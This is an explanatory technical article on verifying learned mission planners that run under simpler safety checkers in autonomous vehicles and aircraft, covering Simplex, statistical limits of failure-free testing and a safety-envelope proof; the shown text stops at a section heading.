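# Independent Verification of Mission-Level Autonomy Outside a Safety Envelope

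## The mission layer and the safety layer

Mission-level autonomy is the ability of a machine to carry out a whole task, such as delivering a parcel or inspecting a pipeline, without a person choosing each step. The software behind it is usually too complex to verify in full, and a growing part of it comes from machine learning. Engineers who build autonomous vehicles, aircraft and spacecraft therefore often pair it with a much simpler program that they can verify and that can stop or divert the machine. The simpler program keeps the machine within safe limits but does not ensure that it finishes its task, so confidence that it will finish requires separate evidence about the complex software.

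A learned planner might drive a delivery vehicle with nobody on board. It uses a map, a list of addresses and sensor data to choose the route and every manoeuvre, including which lane to take, when to pass a parked van and when to turn across traffic. The planner is the *mission layer*, the high-performance software that plans and carries out the task. A checker sits between the planner and the motor, steering and brakes. It compares each command with a few measured quantities, such as the vehicle's speed and the distance to the nearest obstacle, and it can brake. The checker is the *safety layer*, which is simpler, verified software that checks the mission layer's commands and can replace them.

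The *safety envelope* is the set of states or actions within which the vehicle counts as safe and the planner may act freely. An *override* occurs when the checker rejects a command, and the *fallback action* is what the checker does next. Braking is often enough for a road vehicle. A fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in midair, so its fallback may be to climb or circle.

A vehicle can leave the safety envelope well before it hits anything. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour, which can no longer brake in time. In the simplest model, a vehicle at distance d from an obstacle, with brakes that slow it at a rate a, can stop in time only if its speed is at most √(2ad). With a deceleration of 5 metres per second squared and 10 metres of clear road, that limit is 10 metres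 per second, or 36 kilometres per hour. A delivery vehicle doing 12 metres per second at that point is already outside the envelope. The checker has to brake before the vehicle reaches this limit, early enough to allow for delay in the sensors and brakes.

*Run-time assurance* keeps a system safe by monitoring and overriding an untrusted function during operation, instead of verifying that function beforehand. Hobbs and colleagues describe the safety layer as a mathematical function that takes the machine's state and the planner's desired command, u_des, and outputs the command that the machine executes, u_act. The safety layer aims to keep the state within the safety constraints and, as far as that allows, to keep u_act as close as possible to u_des. It does not depend on how the planner works, so developers can retrain or replace the planner without verifying the safety layer again. But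 the function takes account of the delivery only through u_des. If the planner sends the vehicle down the wrong street at a sensible speed, the safety layer passes every command unaltered.

Designs also differ in what happens after an override. In Hobbs and colleagues' terms, a latched system keeps the fallback in control until a specified release condition is met, while an unlatched one hands control back as soon as the machine has returned to the safe set. For the delivery vehicle, this can determine whether a hard brake delays it for two seconds or the whole morning. *Mission continuation* is the ability to continue towards the goal after a fault or an override. The *override rate* is how often the mission layer causes the safety layer to intervene, per hour or per mission.

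### From Simplex to the monitor/actuator pair

The design goes back to the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha and his colleagues developed in the 1990s, initially to make upgrades safer. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a factory whose research department had demonstrated a better process on a pilot plant. The line manager did not want it, because the last attempt to modify the control code had shut the process down completely and cost thousands of dollars. Running the program on three computers and taking a majority vote does not protect against this. If engineers upgrade one computer, the other two outvote it even when the upgrade is good, and if they upgrade two, a bug in the new code makes the system fail.

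Sha and colleagues proposed letting the controllers differ as long as they all satisfy the same requirements. They compared the arrangement to the oxygen mask on an airliner, which is inferior to a pressurised cabin but keeps the passengers alive. They also separated safety specifications, which exclude "mishap states" involving damage or injury, from performance specifications, which cover properties such as response time and accuracy. To demonstrate the approach, they used an inverted pendulum, a rod that falls over without constant correction, and invited audience members to put arbitrary bugs into the control program while it ran. They reported that the changes could improve the control but not degrade it.

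Sha generalised the idea in a 2001 article, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, which Foo summarises in slides of the same name. A high-assurance controller, built from well-understood methods, handles the critical requirements. A high-performance controller, which may contain neural networks, adds desirable extras. This second controller runs the machine as long as the machine's state stays inside a region from which the high-assurance controller can recover.

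Sha illustrates the logic in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* with the example of sorting a list. Suppose engineers have verified a slow sorting program but cannot verify a complicated fast one. They let the fast program rearrange the items but not add, delete or alter any, set a timer, and check the result in a single pass through the list. If the fast program is late or wrong, the slow one sorts the list. The output is correct whatever the fast component does, even if it is a person, and the speed has a known lower bound.

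Controlling a physical machine is harder because it may be impossible to tell whether a command is correct. Sha's system therefore rejects any command that might make the machine unstable and accepts the rest without checking that they are correct. His example of a system in service is the Boeing 777, which has a complex controller and a second one based on the older, simpler control laws of the 747. The complex controller should fly the aircraft within the stability envelope of the simple one. Engineers must still verify that faults in the complex part cannot corrupt the simple part, that the simple part runs on time, and that it works correctly under all the faults the design allows for.

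In these cases the backup does the same job as the component it replaces, only less well. The slow program still sorts, and the 747 control laws still fly the aeroplane. A vehicle whose only fallback is to stop keeps the safety that Simplex provides but loses the lower bound on performance, because stopping does not advance a mission such as delivering a parcel. *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis* (Crenshaw, 2008) describes an early example from a laboratory where test-bed cars had been colliding. Its Simplex prototype improved the vision system, which afterwards reported cars correctly at least 99% of the time, and attached a confidence level to each location. The system stops a car when its location is not well known, which is a sensible precaution but keeps the car from continuing its journey.

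The pattern is still in wide use. *GURU* (2026) traces it into flight control and spacecraft autonomy, and the aviation standard ASTM F3269 builds on it. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer (2026) applied it to mobile robots with a learned controller and tested it by *fault injection*, deliberately introducing an error to see how the system responds. The robots stayed safe. Jäger et al. also note that the learned controller gets only as much freedom as the certified region of the backup allows. If engineers can certify the backup only for a small region, the envelope will be small and, other things equal, there will be more overrides.

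Koopman and Wagner (2016), in *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation*, apply the same division to self-driving cars and call it a monitor/actuator pair. The "actuator" is the learned driving software, which they say "usually works" but might sometimes be unsafe. The monitor is conventional software without machine learning, which enforces a safety envelope and shuts the function down when it detects an unsafe output or state. They report significant success with the approach in practice, for instance with an over-speed shutdown on an unmanned US Army vehicle.

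### Two sets of requirements

Separating the mission layer from the safety layer allows engineers to write two sets of requirements. Functional requirements describe the job, such as reaching the right address on time without circling the block. Safety requirements describe what must never happen, and Koopman and Wagner allocate all of them to the monitor. They ask for a different standard of evidence for each set. Validation of the functional requirements may be extensive but imperfect, since a gap leads to a late parcel. The safety requirements must be complete, since nothing else in the vehicle guards against a hazard that the monitor's rules leave out.

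Even a simple checker is hard to make complete. *Online Verification Concept for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) gives the example of a monitor that checks a planned path only for collisions. The path may be clear of obstacles but require more grip than the tyres have, making the vehicle slide. Koopman and Wagner warn that engineers need to be clever in defining what "safe" means.

If the safety requirements are complete and the monitor works, a planner failure causes a stop instead of a crash. Koopman and Wagner conclude that planner failures become a problem of availability, the share of time that a system can do its job. In their slides, they call such failures "drivability problems".

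The availability argument depends on an adequate failover capability, because a vehicle that shuts down in the fast lane is a hazard. Shutting down the planner does not by itself bring a car to a safe place, and there is no driver to take over, so something has to steer the car to the roadside or stop it in its lane. A short, simple replacement mission of this kind is a *failover mission*. It needs much less than full autonomy because it lasts only seconds. In older terminology, a *fail-safe* system stops safely after a fault, while a *fail-operational* system keeps working. Between normal service and a stop there may be a *degraded mode*, a defined state in which the system continues with reduced capability, such as driving slowly after losing one sensor.

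Some engineers doubt that a simple monitor can ensure safety in traffic by itself. *Certified Control* (2021) lists three properties that a run-time monitor needs and argues that the classic design is unlikely to have all three in an autonomous car. To brake for a child, the delivery vehicle's checker must detect the child, and software that does this reliably on a busy street is not simple. The paper proposes that the main controller give the monitor a certificate for each action, which the monitor checks without interpreting the scene itself. The objection to simple monitors makes the condition in Koopman and Wagner's conclusion harder to meet, but it does not refute the conclusion.

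Calling the remaining problem "availability" can also understate it. A vehicle that brakes safely every hundred metres meets its safety requirements but does not complete its mission. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that earlier work on run-time assurance has focused mainly on platform safety, such as avoiding collisions and staying on the road. It instead examines whether a high-level command leaves the mission feasible, so that the vehicle can still reach its checkpoints, avoid restricted areas and stay within its remaining budget.

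### Why a planner resists verification

Verification determines whether a system meets its requirements, and validation determines whether it meets its users' needs. Hobbs and colleagues express the difference as two questions, "Did we build the system right?" and "Did we build the right system?" For the delivery vehicle, proving that the checker always brakes in time is verification. Running deliveries on real streets for a month and counting the parcels that arrive is closer to validation.

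A learned planner is hard to verify because it has no complete specification. The usual development process for car software ties each test to a written requirement or design document. Koopman and Wagner point out that in a learned system the training data take the place of the requirements, and it is hard to know whether those data are complete. If they lack a moderately rare case, such as a mattress in the road, the planner may not behave as its developers expect. It may also respond differently to two scenes that look almost the same to people.

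The number of states is another obstacle. Sha measures a program's logical complexity by the number of states that someone would have to check. Ten other road users, each in one of a hundred positions, can be arranged in 10²⁰ ways, without counting differences in speed or weather. Testers also cannot safely infer how software will behave in an untested case from its behavior in similar tested ones, because it can respond quite differently to nearly identical inputs.

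Behaviour also differs between runs, even in planners that involve no learning. A randomised path planner generates candidate routes at random and picks the one with the best score. Testers may be able to reproduce its behaviour when they test the planner alone and control the random number generator. In a complete vehicle, the result tends to depend on small differences in the starting conditions, and Koopman and Wagner say that repeating a test exactly can be essentially impossible. A planner may therefore fail a test and later pass it with no change to the code.

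Newer planners make verification harder. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) write in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* that formal verification of foundation models, large models such as those behind chatbots, faces severe problems of scale and specification. They add that a strong benchmark score for the model does not establish that the whole machine using it behaves correctly. Their proposal for the operating machine is again a Simplex architecture, with a verified safe controller under a learned one.

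Developers must still examine the planner. Hobbs and colleagues say run-time assurance can increase confidence in safety but does not replace some confidence in the primary controller. Foo, summarizing Sha's article, likewise calls for rigorous standards in the high-performance part. Most of the evidence must then come from trials, and their value depends on the *operational profile*, meaning the situations a system meets in use and how often it meets them. The profile defines the "common cases". For the delivery vehicle, these might be parked vans, traffic lights and rain, in the proportions found in one city.

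### Two meanings of "independent"

Independent testing of a planner may mean testing the mission layer separately from the safety layer, so that the results reflect the planner's performance alone. It may also mean testing by people other than the developers. The two are easy to confuse, but either can occur without the other. For example, developers can run their own planner in simulation with the checker switched off. An outside laboratory can test the complete vehicle on a course, see the checker brake in time at every junction, and report that the vehicle is safe, but it will learn little about the planner unless it also counts the overrides.

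The separation of the layers matters because an override changes what happens next. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) calls the parts of the same pattern the doer, checker and fallback. It describes an evaluation that recorded simulated runs of a controller and then replayed them with the safety monitor enabled, because an intervention can alter or remove the sequence that leads to an accident. The same effect hides the planner's mistakes in ordinary service. Once the checker has braked, nobody can observe whether the planner would have corrected itself a moment later or driven on.

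Having different people develop and verify the system guards against shared assumptions. Developers who never thought of a mattress in the road will probably leave it out of both the training data and the tests. *GURU* summarises aviation guidance as placing learned components in a development process with independent verification.

Neither kind of independence guarantees that the two layers fail independently. In a *common-cause failure*, one cause disables several layers or many vehicles at once. If the planner and the checker use the same camera, mud on the lens blocks the view of both, and if a whole fleet runs the same software, one bug can stop every vehicle at the same time. Adding copies helps little, since *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) notes that ordinary redundancy remains vulnerable to the correlated and design-level faults common in learned components. Canadian nuclear regulators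 address the problem by requiring a power plant's safety systems to be completely separate from its control systems, according to *Separating Safety and Control Systems to Reduce Complexity*. Testing the planner alone will not reveal that it shares a camera with the checker, so engineers have to inspect the design or run both layers together and cover the lens.

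## How much failure-free testing shows about an untrusted planner

Trials can provide evidence about a planner that nobody fully understands. Testers run missions, count the failures and calculate how high the failure rate could still be. A few thousand hours are enough to show that a planner seldom fails to deliver a parcel. Showing by the same method that it causes a catastrophe less than once in a billion hours would take a hundred vehicles more than three thousand years of driving day and night.

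### The 3/n bound

Suppose the delivery vehicle's planner fails each mission independently with the same unknown probability p. A mission counts as a failure if the parcel does not arrive or the checker has to intervene. The planner then completes n missions in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper confidence bound on p is the value at which this probability equals 0.05. For large n, that value is about −ln(0.05)/n, or roughly 3/n. After 300 missions without a failure, testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that p is below about 1%. After 3,000, the bound is about 0.1%.

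The 95% means that a planner whose failure probability is above 3/n would complete n missions without failure less than 5% of the time. It does not mean there is a 95% chance that this particular planner's failure probability is 3/n or less, since that also depends on what the testers knew about it beforehand. The constant 3 depends on the confidence level. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, note that the car industry sometimes uses 50% for components, which lowers the constant to 0.7.

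The same reasoning applies to operating hours. If failures occur at a constant rate λ, the chance of none in t hours is e^(−λt), and the bound on λ is 3/t. Showing a rate below one failure per 1,000 hours takes about 3,000 failure-free hours, which ten vehicles running day and night would complete in 12.5 days.

A test that allows one failure must run longer than one that allows none. If a planner fails at an average rate of λ per hour, the chance of at most one failure in t hours is e^(−λt)(1 + λt). This falls to 5% when λt is 4.74, which takes about 4,740 hours at one failure per 1,000 hours. Testers have to decide before they start whether to allow a failure. If they plan 3,000 hours and extend to 4,740 only when a failure occurs, a planner that averages one failure per 1,000 hours will pass about 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

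### From a thousand hours to a billion

The most often quoted requirement for civil airliners is fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) argue that this is reasonable. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years, and the system is only one of many on board.

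The table applies the bound to this target, to the mission target above, and to the 2013 death rate on American roads. The road figure comes from Kalra and Paddock and assumes an average speed of 25 miles per hour.

| Target | Hours needed with no failure | Hours needed with one failure | Time for 100 vehicles with no failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 failure per 1,000 hours | 3,000 | 4,740 | 30 hours |
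| 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles | 11 million | 17 million | 12.5 years |
| 1 failure per billion hours | 3 billion | 4.7 billion | 3,400 years |

For road deaths, the 11 million hours correspond to 275 million miles. Driving that far without a death would show only that the rate is no worse than the benchmark. Kalra and Paddock calculate that estimating the rate to within 20% would require observing 96 deaths, which would take about 8.8 billion miles. Injuries and crashes are common enough to measure, and a few million failure-free miles would suffice for them. A fleet of 2,500 vehicles could drive 275 million miles in half a year, but the developer would have to put them all on public roads while they were still unproven. This limits what anyone can know about the rate of road deaths before release. To show a rate of one failure per billion hours, even a fleet of that size would need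 well over a century.

One way engineers have tried to shorten the test is with a *reliability growth model*, which fits a curve to a program's failure rate as testers find and remove bugs, then extrapolates. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, tried this on a program that failed on 98% of inputs after its first repair and on 0.08% after its sixth. They set a target of one failure in a billion ten-hour missions, for a system that takes ten inputs a second. According to the fitted curve, testers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach that target, and the last bug would take about 340,000 years to find.

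Bugs that cause frequent failures show up first. The remaining bugs cause failures less often, so each one takes longer to find, and fixing it improves the program less. Littlewood and Strigini found this pattern in failure data from a command and control system. After 40 failures, the total test time was 22 times the estimated mean time to failure, and after 130 failures it was 70 times the estimate at that point.

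Simulation faster than real time looks more promising for a mission planner, which makes fewer decisions than a flight controller. Butler and Finelli calculate that a program receiving one input per hour would need about 32 years of testing to reach the same target, at a tenth of a second per test. A thousand computers would cut that to 12 days. But the simulator has to produce billions of situations with the right frequencies, including very rare ones, and something has to judge whether each answer was correct. Butler and Finelli point out that judging an answer often takes longer than producing it.

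### Why the planner's errors still affect safety

The checker is meant to provide the safety that trials of the planner cannot demonstrate. The planner's error rate still matters, because an accident happens only if the planner issues a dangerous command and the checker misses it. The accident rate is the rate of dangerous commands times the probability that the checker misses one.

Suppose the planner issues one dangerous command per 1,000 hours and the checker misses one in 100,000 of those commands. The accident rate is 10⁻³ × 10⁻⁵, or 10⁻⁸ per hour. Testers could never measure that rate directly, but they might hope to measure the two factors.

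The second factor has to be the probability of a miss *given that the planner has made a dangerous mistake*. Suppose a fault in shared perception, such as mud on a common camera, defeats the checker in 1% of those cases. The accident rate becomes about 10⁻³ × 10⁻², or 10⁻⁵ per hour, which is a thousand times worse. Making the checker's own logic ten times better would hardly change this. A planner that made a tenth as many dangerous mistakes would lower the rate to about 10⁻⁶ per hour, if the shared fault still defeated the checker in 1% of those cases.

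Ordinary driving is a slow way to discover such a fault. By the 3/n bound, the checker must catch 300 dangerous commands in a row for testers to show that it misses fewer than 1%. At one dangerous command per 1,000 hours, that takes 300,000 hours. Showing a miss rate below 1 in 100,000 would require 300,000 dangerous commands, so engineers turn to fault injection.

Developing versions of a program separately does not make their failures independent. In an experiment that Butler and Finelli recount, John Knight and Nancy Leveson collected 27 versions of the same program and ran them on a million inputs. Several versions failed on the same input far more often than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini explain that this can happen even if programmers don't make the same mistake, because some inputs are harder than others for everyone.

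A small example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose 1% of street scenes are hard, such as a child in dark clothes at night. The planner and the checker each fail on a tenth of the hard scenes and on none of the others, so each fails in one scene in 1,000. Even if their failures are independent within the hard scenes, both fail in one scene in 10,000, which is 100 times the one in a million obtained by multiplying their overall failure rates.

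Failure-free testing may not expose a false assumption of independence either. Butler and Finelli imagine programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If they failed independently, two of them would fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If the true figure were once in 10 million hours, engineers could test for a hundred years, probably see no joint failure, and wrongly conclude that the programs were independent.

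### A checker that may be perfect

*Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) describes one special case in which multiplication is legitimate. The idea came from the assessment of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two systems that can each shut down the reactor. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of code, and nobody thought it plausible to claim that the code was fault-free. The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler, so an assessor might reasonably believe, without being certain, that it has no design faults.

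Littlewood and Rushby call such a channel "possibly perfect", where perfect means that it will never fail in a way that matters for safety. Let p_A be the probability that the complex channel A fails when the reactor needs to shut down, and p_B the probability that the simple channel B is *not* perfect. The system can fail only if A fails and B is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby pessimistically assume that an imperfect B fails every time A does.

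The two probabilities can be multiplied because whether B contains a fault is fixed when engineers build it and does not vary from one shutdown to the next. Knowing that B is imperfect therefore does not change the probability that A will fail on a given shutdown. A hard case can make two faulty programs fail together, but it does not affect whether B has a fault. The probability of system failure is thus at most p_A × p_B.

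Nobody knows either number exactly, and doubts about the two channels may be connected. If assessors see A fail in testing, they may suspect that the engineers misunderstood the requirements for both. Littlewood and Rushby put all such shared doubts into a separate probability C and derive a bound of roughly C + P_A × P_B, where P_A and P_B are the assessors' own estimates. If C is 10⁻⁵, P_A is 10⁻³ and P_B is 10⁻², the bound is 2 × 10⁻⁵. They consider it feasible to establish a P_A as low as about 10⁻⁴ by random testing. Once P_A × P_B is well below C, however, improving either channel barely lowers the bound.

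A planner with a checker is closer to a monitored architecture, in which channel A (the planner) runs all the time and channel B (the checker) raises an alarm. The rate of undetected failures is at most M + F_A × P_B, where M is the rate of failures that come from shared parts such as sensors, F_A is the rate at which the planner violates a safety requirement, and P_B is the probability that the checker is imperfect. If the delivery vehicle's planner issues one dangerous command per 1,000 hours, the checker has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being imperfect, and shared perception contributes 10⁻⁵ failures per hour, the bound is 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, nearly all of it from shared perception.

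Littlewood and Rushby think that good design can make M small, but they describe an aircraft whose design did not. In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe although there was plenty of fuel in other tanks. The computer controlling the pumps could no longer get commands to them. A separate device monitored the fuel level, but its alarm depended on the system it was monitoring, because the warning computer would accept the alarm only if both fuel computers had failed.

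The model also covers false alarms, which the checker alone causes and which directly affect the mission. In May 1997, a monitor on an Airbus A300 treated roll rates above 40 degrees per second as evidence of faulty data. The aircraft had stalled and really was rolling that fast, so the monitor triggered a reset that blanked the pilots' instrument screens while they were trying to recover. The monitor worked as its designers intended, but they had chosen a poor indicator of faulty data.

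Littlewood and Rushby conclude that the notion of perfection doesn't suit the match between a monitored quantity and the event it indicates, because the match is better in some situations than in others. This limits how useful their result is for a road vehicle. The rule "brake if the distance is less than v²/2a" may well be free of faults, but detecting the child whose distance the rule needs is a matter of reliability, so the problem of hard scenes applies again.

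### Adding what engineers already believe

The 3/n bound doesn't use any prior knowledge about the planner, but Bayesian inference does. An assessor assigns a probability to each possible failure rate before the test, then raises the probabilities of rates that fit the results and lowers the others. Littlewood and Strigini show that an assessor who starts in complete ignorance learns little. After t hours without a failure, the chance of another t hours without one is only one half, so the assessor would have to observe a billion failure-free hours before giving even odds to another billion.

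Stronger starting beliefs shorten the test, but it is hard to justify a full distribution for them, and a convenient choice can make the result too optimistic. In *conservative Bayesian inference*, the assessor states only one or two beliefs, and the result is the least favourable answer from any distribution consistent with them. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and Flynn, 2019) applies a version of this method to self-driving cars.

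In a simple case, the assessor is sure to degree θ that the planner's failure rate is at most ε, and wants to be sure that it is at most a less demanding rate b. The least favourable distribution puts θ exactly at ε and the rest just above b, where a bad planner has the best chance of getting through the test unnoticed. After t hours without a failure, the confidence that the rate is at most b is

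θe^(−εt) / [θe^(−εt) + (1 − θ)e^(−bt)].

Suppose the assessor is 90% sure that the planner fails less than once per 10,000 hours, and wants 95% confidence that it fails less than once per 1,000 hours. About 830 failure-free hours are enough, compared with 3,000 without the prior belief. If the assessor is only 50% sure at the start, the requirement is about 3,270 hours, so the prior belief doesn't reduce the testing needed.

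The method does not remove the billion-hour problem. If every rate in the example is a million times smaller, the test becomes a million times longer, and even the assessor who starts out 90% sure needs 830 million hours. An assessor who starts out 95% sure needs no test, but that confidence comes from something other than the test. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) suggests that conservative Bayesian inference could make the amount of road testing feasible if confidence in the vehicle is already fairly high, but the arithmetic supports this only when that confidence is very high.

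Such confidence is difficult to justify for a learned planner, which lacks a simple design and a proof. A developer might cite a good record with earlier products. Littlewood and Strigini use a formula in which someone who starts with no knowledge and sees n successes in n projects should expect the next to succeed with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes give 92%, but only if the new project resembles the old ones, and there is no accepted measure of similarity between programs. A verified checker can support a strong prior belief that the whole vehicle is safe, but not that the parcels will arrive.

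*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) shows that naive attempts at conservatism may produce over-optimistic results. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* finds a similar problem in records of a checker's decisions. If testers log only that the checker was wrong, and not whether it missed a danger or braked unnecessarily, even a cautious use of the data can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions. Testers who want to use their records this way have to record the two kinds of error separately from the start.

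### Representative and independent missions

All these calculations assume that the test missions match the operational profile. Suppose it rains on 10% of real deliveries but on only 1% of 3,000 test missions. Then 30 test missions took place in the rain, and 30 successes show only that the planner fails on fewer than 10% of rainy missions. Rain alone could therefore cause failures on 1% of real deliveries, ten times the 0.1% that the bound appears to guarantee.

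There is no simple rule for applying a result from one city to another. Littlewood and Strigini noted that engineers had no way to describe how much stress an environment puts on software, and so could not convert a failure rate from one environment to the next. Assessors can sometimes argue that the rate should be higher or lower in the new environment. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* covers the case of a vehicle known to have moved to a less stressful environment. Tests that engineers pick because they expect the planner to fail, as in scenario search, are good at finding faults, but engineers cannot use the results in the bound without correcting for how rare the scenarios are.

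Independence is just as easy to overestimate. If testers send vehicles out in groups of ten, and all ten meet the same weather and roadworks and succeed or fail together, then 3,000 missions count as only 300 independent ones, and the bound rises from 0.1% to 1%. Fleets that collect their hours quickly are especially prone to this problem. A thousand vehicles can log 3,000 hours in an afternoon, but those hours all share that afternoon's conditions, and an event such as the San Francisco blackout of December 2025 affects all the vehicles at once.

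Statisticians can relax the assumption that trials are independent. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, add a second unknown to the usual failure probability, the probability that a failure is immediately followed by another. The two probabilities are equal if trials are independent, and an assessor can examine how the conclusion changes when they differ. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* describes independence as an approximation at best for a run-time checker that makes many decisions on one journey. Counting whole missions is safer than counting decisions, though it gives the tester far fewer trials.

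### What survives an update

The bound also assumes that the software stays the same, but developers change planners often. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* takes the strict position that a test supports a reliability claim only for the version tested. A developer who releases an update every week would need 18 vehicles running day and night to collect 3,000 hours on each version before releasing the next.

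Test hours from before an update do not count toward the new version, even when the update only repairs a fault. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse this might make the program. They see no way to gain confidence in a repair except to run the repaired software for a long time.

Trends across versions are weaker evidence. Zhao and colleagues fitted reliability growth models to 51 months of disengagements (when a human driver took over) in Waymo's road tests. They found that the models could help plan further tests if their accuracy was suitably checked. But a general trend towards fewer failures does not rule out a bad release, and *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* rejects safety claims based on extrapolating disengagements.

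Recent statistical work allows some evidence from before a software change to count towards the new version. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* describes how Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues showed how to argue from safe operation before a change to safety after it, assuming that the change was an improvement. The formula for conservative Bayesian inference gives an idea of how much testing such an assumption can save. Suppose an assessor is 95% sure that the old planner failed less than once per 10,000 hours, and 90% sure that the update made it no worse. These doubts add up to at most 15%, so the assessor can be at least 85% sure that the new version also fails less than once per 10,000 hours. To be 95% confident of fewer than one failure per 1,000 hours, the assessor then needs about 1,340 failure-free hours on the new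 version instead of 3,000. If the assessor is only 50% sure about the update, the figure is about 3,500 hours, so the old record saves no testing.

The result depends almost entirely on the belief about the update. In conventional engineering, designers can replace one part, test it separately, and argue that the rest of the machine is as good as before. Retraining a neural network may alter every weight, so there may be no unchanged part to which that argument applies. A developer who adjusts one speed limit in the planner has much stronger grounds for counting the earlier test hours than one who retrains it on a new city.

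Evidence about the checker carries over better to a new planner, but how well depends on the kind of evidence. A proof that the checker's logic is free of faults covers every command it could receive, so it holds for the new planner too. A measured miss rate may change with the planner, even if the checker's code is unchanged. If the old planner's dangerous commands were mostly late braking and the new one's are mostly bad turns, the checker may catch a different share of them.

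Developers can also limit how much depends on each new version while they collect evidence about it. Bishop and colleagues, whose work the same 2026 paper summarises, apply conservative Bayesian inference to staged release. They calculate a lower bound on the probability that the vehicles will run without failure for a limited future period, and expand the deployment as failure-free operation raises that bound. In the example above, ten vehicles would complete the 1,340 hours in less than six days, while the rest of the fleet kept using the old planner.

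## What a safety layer proves, and why finishing the mission is not included

A proof about the safety layer can cover every possible planner because it does not depend on how the planner chooses its commands. For the same reason, it cannot show that those commands will complete the mission. Engineers can prove that the machine stays inside its safety envelope, but a delivery vehicle could meet that standard by staying parked and making no deliveries.

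### The proof

Let S be a set of states that all count as safe. For the delivery vehicle, S could contain every combination of speed v and distance d to the nearest obstacle for which v² ≤ 2ad, so that the vehicle can still brake in time. The proof needs three assumptions:

1. From every state in S, the fallback action is safe and leads to another state in S.
2. The check is sound, meaning that the checker passes a command only if the vehicle will stay in S until the next check.
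3. The vehicle starts in S.

Suppose the vehicle is in S when the planner proposes a command. If the checker passes the command, the vehicle stays in S because the check is sound. If the checker rejects it, the vehicle takes the fallback action, which also keeps it in S. Either way, the vehicle is in S at the next check, where the same argument applies. Since it started in S, it never leaves, and every action it takes is safe. The argument would hold even if the planner chose its commands at random.

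Suppose the vehicle is travelling at 9 metres per second, 8.2 metres from a parked van. Its brakes slow it at 5 metres per second squared, so it needs 8.1 metres to stop and is just inside S. The planner proposes to hold the speed. By the next check, a tenth of a second later, the van would be only 7.3 metres away, so the checker rejects the command and brakes. The vehicle slows to 8.5 metres per second and ends up 7.325 metres from the van, with a stopping distance of 7.225 metres. Its margin is still 10 centimetres, the same as before the override.

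Soundness restricts only the commands the checker passes. A sound checker can reject many harmless commands, and the proof still holds.

### What the assumptions cost

It is hard to find a set S that is both large and provably safe. Control theorists call the largest possible one the *viability kernel*, which contains every state from which some sequence of commands keeps the machine safe forever. A short formula describes it for a car approaching a wall. For complicated machines, Hobbs and colleagues warn that the sets engineers can calculate in advance may be much smaller than the viability kernel. The safety layer then blocks the planner from some actions that would have been safe.

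The safety layer can instead do part of the work during operation. It simulates the fallback from the current state and checks that the fallback ends in a small set already known to be safe, such as standing still, an aircraft's loiter circle, or a safe orbit. This avoids calculating a large S beforehand, but the prediction becomes less reliable the further ahead the simulation runs.

A sound check must also allow for the time between checks. *SOTER* (Desai, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018) presents a programming framework for robots in which a decision module runs once every Δ seconds. Each time it runs, the module accounts for everything the robot could do in the next 2Δ seconds under any commands. At 10 metres per second, a vehicle covers 2 metres in that time if Δ is 0.1 seconds, but 20 metres if Δ is 1 second. Less frequent checks therefore push the boundary of the envelope farther from obstacles.

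The computer also has to run the safe controller on time. In 104 hours of simulated drone flights with SOTER, the safe controllers took over and averted a potential failure 109 times, but the drone crashed 34 times. In every crash, the decision module had switched correctly, but the computer had not run the safe controller soon enough. Desai and colleagues expect a real-time operating system to prevent such crashes. The crashes do not contradict their theorem, which assumes that the safe controller runs on schedule, but a user who reads only the theorem would not expect them.

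All the calculations depend on a model of the machine, and Jäger and colleagues measured how much errors in that model can matter. They injected steering faults into the planner's commands for a delivery robot that had to stay within 1 metre of its path. With a safety check that looked one control period (0.05 seconds) ahead, the robot stayed within the limit in all 4,000 simulated runs, which used the same equations as the proof. With the same check, the real robot's worst deviations ranged from 5.4 to 11.4 metres, depending on the curve and the backup controller. The researchers used a more detailed simulator to choose a look-ahead of ten periods, but the real robot still broke the limit three times. With fifteen periods, it stayed within 0.69 metres. The look-ahead that kept the real robot safe therefore came from experiments, and it makes the safety layer intervene earlier.

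A parked vehicle can easily start in S, but events that the model leaves out can later push it out of S without any command from the planner. For example, a child may step out from behind a van 3 metres ahead. Engineers can include hidden pedestrians in the model, but a vehicle that must always be able to stop within 3 metres cannot pass a parked van at more than about 5.5 metres per second (20 kilometres per hour). This makes every delivery slower on a street lined with vans.

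### Safety and liveness

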